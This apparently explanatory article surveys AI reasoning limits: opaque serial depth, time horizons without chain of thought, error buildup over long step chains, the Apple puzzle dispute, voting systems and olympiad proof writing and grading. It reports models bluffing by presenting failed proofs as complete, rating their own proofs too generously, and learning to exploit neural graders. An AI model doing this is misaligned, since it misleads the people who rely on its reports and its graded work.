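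In one example, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank, then answered that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Earlier research had traced such errors to the way models process text in layers. A model may settle on "river bank" only in its deep layers, and the shallow layers that process later words can't use that result. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

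A model may not use what it has written down. In a guessing game, a version of Gemini 3 with a chain of thought wrote that its secret number was 42, then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

Mozer and colleagues instead favour recurrence, in which deep layers pass their results back to shallow layers as the model moves through a text. This slows training, because a fully recurrent model would have to go through the text in order during training as well as generation. A transformer can train on all the tokens in parallel. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 96-layer transformer and a text of 32,768 tokens. Training on the text takes 96 serial steps, whereas generating it takes 96 × 32,768, or about 3.1 million. Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence later.

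### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare designs because layers can contain different amounts of serial work. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a more exact measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a point people can interpret, such as a written token. They count length in elementary operations on at most two numbers, so adding up 1,024 numbers has a depth of 10. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so they calculate an upper bound.

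For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds on depth range from 4,490 arithmetic operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the smallest model's depth. A single step of what a person would call reasoning may take thousands of these operations.

Someone has to decide which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a model's written tokens if it first learned to produce them by imitating text or other material that people can understand. They still count them if later training makes the text hard to follow. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximate formula, with each logarithm rounded up:

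depth = layers × (4 × log₂(embedding size) + log₂(text length) + 17)

A hypothetical model with 100 layers, an embedding size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has an opaque depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Writing a longer chain of thought within this text length doesn't change the opaque depth, because every token ends one opaque stretch and begins another. If the model instead passed hidden numbers from one pass to the next for 1,000 passes, without turning them into text, its opaque depth would be 8.6 million.

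Redwood Research found no depth above 17,000 among openly available models that write out a chain of thought, and the maximum has grown slowly in recent years. It doesn't know the depths of the leading companies' private models but would be surprised if any were more than twice that.

### How much models can do without a chain of thought

Depth is a feature of a model's design, and measuring what models achieve with it takes a different kind of study. In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes without a chain of thought.

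In June 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues extended this work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from writing reasoning before the answer. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time humans take to do a task, and found the task length at which success fell to 50%.

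Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 reached a time horizon of about three minutes. Across models, this horizon had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Greenblatt reported a slightly higher figure for an older model, but the two studies used different sets of questions, so this doesn't mean that models got worse.

The human times are a weak point. Ward and colleagues had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but for the rest they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate how long a person would take. If every estimate were twice the true time, the three-minute figure would also be twice too high, but the doubling time would not change. If the estimates were too long mainly for hard questions, progress would look faster than it was. They found a similar doubling time when they used only questions with measured times, which makes a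 large error of this kind less likely.

They also measured difficulty without human times, by counting the fewest tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily perform 1,500 dependent steps in one pass, because some questions tested memory and a model may do in parallel what o3-mini wrote out in order. But reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately, so the test may understate what they can do.

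With written reasoning, METR had found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks. At these rates, three years would multiply the time horizon by about 8 without a chain of thought and by about 65 with one. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the interval for the doubling time without a chain of thought, 167 to 691 days, includes 182. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the improvement since then to written reasoning. The slow growth in the depth of openly available models fits this explanation.

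## Whether errors build up over a long chain of steps

Written reasoning lets a model take as many dependent steps as it has room for, but it can make a mistake at every step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the result wrong, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it gets through 10 steps about 90% of the time, but through 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

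The best-known advocate of this argument is Yann LeCun. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) cites a slide he titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", from a debate in March 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. An autoregressive model writes each token based on the ones before it. Harth's claim that one wrong step ruins a whole chain of thought is a version of the same argument.

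### From step accuracy to chain length

Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Step accuracy (p) | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

According to the formula, a model with a fixed error rate is very unlikely to complete a long chain, but small improvements in accuracy can greatly increase the length it can handle. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a score on single-step questions, yet it lets the model complete a chain ten times as long. Improvements at low accuracy help much less. Going from 50% to 60% per step lengthens the chain only from 1 step to 1.4.

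Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. METR first estimated that the length of the software tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. Under the formula, this doubling only requires the error rate per step to halve every seven months, and each halving adds fewer points to the score on a short test than the last. Harth's made-up figures fit the same pattern. A 50% chance of completing four steps corresponds to a step accuracy of about 84%, and a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps corresponds to about 99.93%.

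All this assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made both assumptions to keep the calculation simple, but in their experiments accuracy varied from step to step.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

One experiment tested how well models carry out a plan that they don't have to devise. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. In every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The model was given both the plan, in the form of the words, and the knowledge, in the form of the dictionary, so it only had to keep carrying out the steps without making a mistake.

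In the first tests, the models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could do a single step nearly as well.

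Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To test whether this was because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

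Reasoning models didn't have this problem. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than a plausible continuation. Another possible cause is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each new turn afresh.

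Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek's V3 failed at four when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If any single error makes the total wrong, GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. It doesn't show that GPT-5 can complete 2,176 steps that each depend on the last, because a list of that length can be added in pairs in 12 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that this version of the task could in theory be done in parallel.

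Later steps can also be harder in themselves. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. At each step, the models received the correct earlier terms and new data, and had to cancel the effect of every known term before they could work out the next. As the number of known terms grew, the models' success at finding the next one collapsed, sooner in small models than in the leading ones. No mistakes had built up, because the earlier terms were always correct, but each step required more work. When the models could write and run programs, this collapse didn't occur, even in small models.

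### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore replaced steps with minutes of human working time. He used METR's results for agents, which are models that work through many actions with tools such as a code editor, on 170 tasks in software engineering and related fields. His proposal was that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom:

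success rate = 0.5^(task length / time horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. The formula also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

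The fit was only approximate. A constant failure rate would put the length for 80% success at about a third of the time horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it at a quarter to a sixth. People also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would allow. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

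In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

success rate = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here t is the task length, λ sets the scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate stays constant if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

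The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a time horizon of one hour, the half-life formula predicts 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts it on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and it predicts 99% success on tasks about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that such figures are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

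The failure rate may only appear to fall during a task because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes, with a constant failure rate in each. Agents would then succeed at 72% of ten-minute tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, that would imply 4% success at 100 minutes, but the mixture gives 25% because agents still complete half of the easier ones. The overall failure rate falls with task length even though it stays constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind METR uses can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

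Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a 30-minute task as once at a 60-minute task. If the rate falls during the task, two successes are as likely as one success at a task more than twice as long. If it rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the best models, the equivalent task was typically only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising rate.

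That result is fragile. In the newer of METR's two data sets, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The rate might also rise only because long tasks are harder for AI than one would expect from their human times. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

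In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed completely once a puzzle became large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had chosen puzzles because they could increase the size without changing the rules, and because a program could check every move. They used four:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a pile of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
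- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue pieces in a row that has one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size for every model, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as those with one, or better. For Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

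In Tower of Hanoi, even a small constant error rate would look like a collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right solves the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks, 8% with 8 disks and almost never with 10. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, models received a simple rule for choosing each move and had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. As the number of moves requested increased, accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were accumulating.

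The same explanation doesn't work for River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models had rarely been trained on them.

Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team scored these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short. When someone else repeated the Hanoi test, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly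 always got it right, though there were few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and the revised paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple covers only river crossings with fewer than six pairs. The objection about output length was weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, by Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. The Apple team removed the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and pointed out that, with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for the model to have run out of space. To test whether random choices were causing the errors, they also had R1 always pick its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed.

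Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time so that the length of an answer would not be a problem, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable crossings it did far better than the Apple results had suggested, and the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

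Lawsen's programs are good evidence that the models knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi but failed to carry out the method by hand. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure the ability to carry out steps by hand, like a teacher who forbids software in a calculus exam. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different abilities. A model has less need to list a thousand moves itself if it can write a correct program, but it must still be able to follow its own reasoning when it has no program to call on.

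The pattern persists in later models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles without partial credit. Accuracy was high on small versions, then dropped steeply, often by more than half, at a size that depended on the puzzle. They interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect true reasoning to degrade gradually. But the formula they give for Tower of Hanoi, pⁿ, predicts a steep drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

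Block stacking gave a better result. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on block-stacking problems, even when the researchers disguised them. The model used its chain of thought as working memory to track which block rested on which, and the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of steps.

### Checking and voting

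A mistake does no lasting harm if something catches it in time. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Adding a checker that catches 90% of those errors and has the model correct them lowers the error rate to 0.1% and raises that length to 693 steps. A second checker that caught 90% of the remaining errors would raise it to 6,931, but one that missed the same errors as the first would add nothing. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean's can reject every invalid step.

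Voting can do a similar job when no checker is available. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used voting to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so it never includes a long record of the model's earlier work. MAKER samples several answers to each prompt and accepts the first one to get three votes ahead of every other. It discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because such responses are more often wrong.

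If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins by a lead of m votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^m)

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If the model votes repeatedly on each move, and a move is accepted only when it leads by three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of finishing without an error rises to 99.9%. A lead of four votes would give the same chance on a chain a thousand times longer. In the actual run, MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model, and made no errors.

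This success depended on favourable conditions. The prompt supplied the strategy. The puzzle divides into tiny steps, each of which needs only a short description of the disks. The right answer also has to be the most likely one at every step. If the model picks the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead gives it less than 2% of the time.

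Voting also helps only if the errors are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues tried 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, and long or badly formatted responses tended to be wrong on the same steps. They consider planning, where several different answers may be reasonable, an open problem for this method.

Voting failed on larger boards in Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, made almost no errors on most moves, but on larger boards it got a few positions wrong more than half the time. Taking more votes only confirmed the wrong move, and because each request started afresh, later steps could not correct it.

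To fix this, they had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, so that the consequences of a bad move might become visible. They then combined plans that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved boards with up to 13 pieces of each colour (195 moves), whereas the one-move method failed beyond 11 (143 moves). Different models made errors at largely different positions, so a vote among several models might get some moves right that a single model gets wrong.

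## Writing a full proof instead of a final answer

A program can check every move in the puzzles above, but there is no comparably quick way to check a proof written in ordinary language, and a single gap can invalidate the proof.

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest secondary-school students, shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. It asks for every positive integer k that makes the following expression a whole number for all positive integers n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n:

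(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

For n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1) / 3, which is a whole number if k is even and a fraction if k is odd. That rules out every odd k. Even values of k look promising. With n = 3, for example, k = 2 gives 5 and k = 4 gives 41. A solver who guesses "all even k" has the right answer after a few minutes, but the contest also requires a proof that every even k works for every n.

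### The 2025 US olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six USAMO problems to eleven reasoning models. They tested six models within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could have entered the training data, and the other five later. Each model tried each problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote marking schemes, and two of them independently marked each solution out of 7. The solutions were anonymous, though not fully for the five later models.

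Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42 (less than 5%). Those seven produced 168 solutions, and only one earned full marks. The best model, a version of R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points (30%), nearly all of them on the two easiest problems. It came out after the problems were public, so its training data might have included solutions. The best model released before then, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 10.3 points (about 25%). On Problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. Yet models of this generation matched top students in contests that ask only for a number.

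The judges recorded the first mistake in each failed solution, most commonly faulty logic. In one attempt, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single case and then used it for all cases. Models also dismissed crucial steps as trivial, or assumed that patterns in small cases continued. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges couldn't find. The models mostly calculated correctly, so these failures don't look like the random slips that ruin a long Tower of Hanoi solution. A model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

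Some of the errors probably came from training on final answers. One model, QwQ, worked out that even values of k satisfy Problem 5, then put the single number 2 in a box as its answer. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as complete.

### Olympiad scores since then

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth 7 points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of them and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It worked within the time limit, without internet access or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former IMO medallists independently graded the proofs for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think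 got the same score from the contest's official graders, also within the time limit.

*MathArena* (2025) reports that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same problems. Both gold-medal systems failed at Problem 6, while five students solved all six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the systems didn't even find the right final answer to Problem 6. It describes that problem as very hard and requiring creativity, whereas the obvious approach works on Problem 5.

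IMO president Gregor Dolinar said that the organisation couldn't verify the systems' methods, how much computing power they used or whether they had human help, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The official grading therefore shows that the proofs were correct, but not how many attempts the systems made to produce them.

A year later, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu, solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, and the official graders gave each the full 42 points. Only seven of the 666 students did as well. The companies got the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing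 among solutions. The companies didn't disclose how many attempts their systems made.

Other perfect scores came from weaker grading. An investor reported 42 points for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Claude did the grading.

Scores rose just as sharply on the US contest. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team that runs the MathArena evaluation platform, reports scores of 98% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for GPT-5.4 on the 2026 USAMO. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%, so not all leading models had this ability yet in spring 2026. The contest has only six new problems each year, so small differences between models mean little, but the rise in the best score from 30% to 98% is too large to be luck.

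### Training a model to grade proofs

DeepSeek published one way of getting such gains. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to reward the proof instead of the final answer, so they needed a second model to read and grade proofs.

They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it. If an expert gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

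1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has the same weakness as a reward for final answers. A verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 gets full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. So experts also scored the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed just as accurate.

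Next came the model that writes the proofs, the generator. When asked to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even where the verifier easily found faults. The researchers therefore made it write a self-assessment after each proof, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment's share of the reward depends on whether it agrees with the verifier's score and identifies real faults. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model admits that it is worthless and explains why, and 0 if the model claims it is complete. Bluffing therefore lowers the reward, which it did not do in final-answer training.

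As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find. To label each new proof, the researchers ran the verifier on it many times and had the meta-verifier check the reported faults. They gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or 1 if no report was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones.

To solve the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs using the criticism from those checks, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best student scored 90.

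DeepSeek made a different choice for R1, avoiding neural judges because models learn to exploit them. The meta-verifier makes this exploitation harder but doesn't rule it out. If the verifier misses an error, the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as correct.

### How far model graders can be trusted

Early model graders scored proofs far too high. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade proofs using the marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own USAMO solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

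By 2026 the best graders were much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4's marks for the three models in its comparison were all within one percentage point of the final, human-reviewed marks. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 86%, compared with a final mark of 74%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own 59%, compared with 47%. Humans reviewed the solutions after the models had graded them, which may have made agreement more likely.

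Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planting subtle errors in correct USAMO solutions. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts' marks as closely as two experts agreed with each other. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 85% of the time. The IMO tries to limit such differences with a marking scheme that fixes in advance what typical kinds of progress are worth. Evan Chen, who helped grade the 2024 and 2025 contests, explains this in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). An unusual or messy proof still takes much longer to grade, because the graders have to work out whether it is valid and how serious any gap is.

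Model graders can be too lenient, as they were with NVIDIA's official entry in the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built from three versions of the company's Nemotron model. It accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements by two of the versions gave it a perfect score. The system scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own graders had estimated about 32. A separate jury of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models graded the proofs after the contest and was also too lenient on Problems 3 and 6. Adding graders from other companies would therefore not have helped here, just as voting fails when voters share a mistake.

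On a test set of 300 proofs, the rule requiring 16 perfect scores accepted about 1% of the faulty proofs but also rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 perfect scores accepted 17% of the faulty ones. One faulty proof received a perfect score from every version of the model in every judgement, although a counterexample disproves its conclusion. These rates treat the outside model jury's marks as correct, so they don't count any errors that all the models share.

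### Searching for proofs in Lean

A model that writes its proofs in Lean can learn without a grader that reads prose. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented system of this kind. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving a theorem as a game. The position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short Lean command that changes the position. Lean runs valid tactics and rejects invalid ones.

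In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests promising tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the suggestions, evaluates the resulting positions with the network, and concentrates on the most promising lines. The system loses one point for each tactic, so it favors short proofs. If a proof splits into separate parts, AlphaProof counts only the length of the longest part, so its measure of difficulty is closely related to serial depth.

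The network learned first from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in human-written Lean proofs. For the main stage of training, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, often in many versions, producing about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and used the attempts that Lean accepted to improve the network. For a very hard problem, it could also generate many variants, such as simpler or more general ones, and train on those before returning to the original.

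At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. With a second system for geometry, it reached silver-medal level, one point short of gold. The computation took days, far longer than the students had, and people had to translate the problems into Lean. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Google's 2025 system didn't need this translation.

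Translation is the weak point of this approach. Suppose someone translates into Lean the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and writes each term as 2i − 1 instead of 2i + 1, forgetting that i starts from 0. Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the terms become 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on. For n ≥ 1 they add up to (n − 1)² instead of n², so the Lean statement is false. This does no harm in training, because AlphaProof can disprove the faulty statement and learn from doing so. Hubert and colleagues deliberately kept bad translations for this reason.

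In a contest or in research, a valid formal proof can be worthless if the answer it proves only restates the question. In the Lean version of Problem 5, the system might have to fill in a set and prove that it contains exactly the right values of k. A system could fill in "the set of all k for which the expression is always a whole number". Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, because the statement is true by definition, but the proof wouldn't show which values of k those are.

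*Magenta* (2026) describes a system that adds a judge after Lean. The judge compares the original problem and informal solution with the Lean statement and proof, and rejects the result if they differ in substance. This reintroduces a fallible grader, but its task is easier because Lean has already checked the logic. The MathArena team had a human expert check each statement in its own Lean benchmark.

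That benchmark contains 41 results from recent research papers, and in May 2026 GPT-5.5 could prove only 17% of them in Lean. It scored 74% on research questions with a final answer. The gap reflects more than the difficulty of writing proofs, because the questions differ and a Lean proof may need thousands of lines to formalise background theory for the first time. Software that organises a model's work can help a great deal. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), a system that repeats a cycle of solving, reviewing and verifying raised the number of Lean-Eval problems GPT-5.6 solved from 112 to 251, out of 304. The system also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate contest problems in formal language.

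### Attempts, selection and reliability

A correct proof isn't evidence of reliable serial reasoning if it was the one success among many failures. Suppose a proof takes 100 dependent steps and a model gets 95.5% of steps right. It would then complete the proof in only 1% of attempts. NVIDIA's system made 384 attempts at each IMO problem in its first round alone. With that many independent attempts, and a grader that always recognised a correct proof, the hypothetical model would have a 98% chance of submitting one. To have the same chance with a single attempt, it would need to get 99.98% of steps right.

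Real attempts are less independent than this. When Moshkov and colleagues doubled one model version's attempts from 128 to 256 per problem, its score on 30 test problems rose only from 135 to 139 points out of 210. Using the same amount of computation for attempts by a differently trained version raised the score to 159. The system's success therefore owes much more to varied approaches and the choice among them than to repetition.

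Anthropic ran a cleaner test on Claude Opus 5. The model had no tools and no software to organise its work. It wrote four solutions to each 2026 IMO problem, and a panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked the first solution to each problem, a choice fixed in advance, and gave every one full marks. If the 24 solutions count as independent trials, the model's average success rate on these problems is probably above 88%. With only the six human-marked solutions, the same calculation gives 61%. (The company had to rerun one solution because the model had used up its output limit.)

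This largely answers the objection about selecting the best attempt, at least for one model and one contest. But the model may still make mistakes often while it reasons. Each response could run to 256,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room to try an approach, find an error and start again, and the graders saw only the finished proof. For most purposes, recovering from errors is as useful as avoiding them. But because the model can recover, we can't calculate its accuracy per step from its success at the IMO the way we can from a count of Tower of Hanoi moves.

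The software around a model also matters. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares several models on the 2026 IMO problems, running each in its developer's own coding agent and in a shared system called AutoFyn. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. Better organisation helped weaker models use the ability they had, but it didn't get them through the hardest step. Only the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, solved Problem 3, and the others failed in all 18 of their runs across the two systems.

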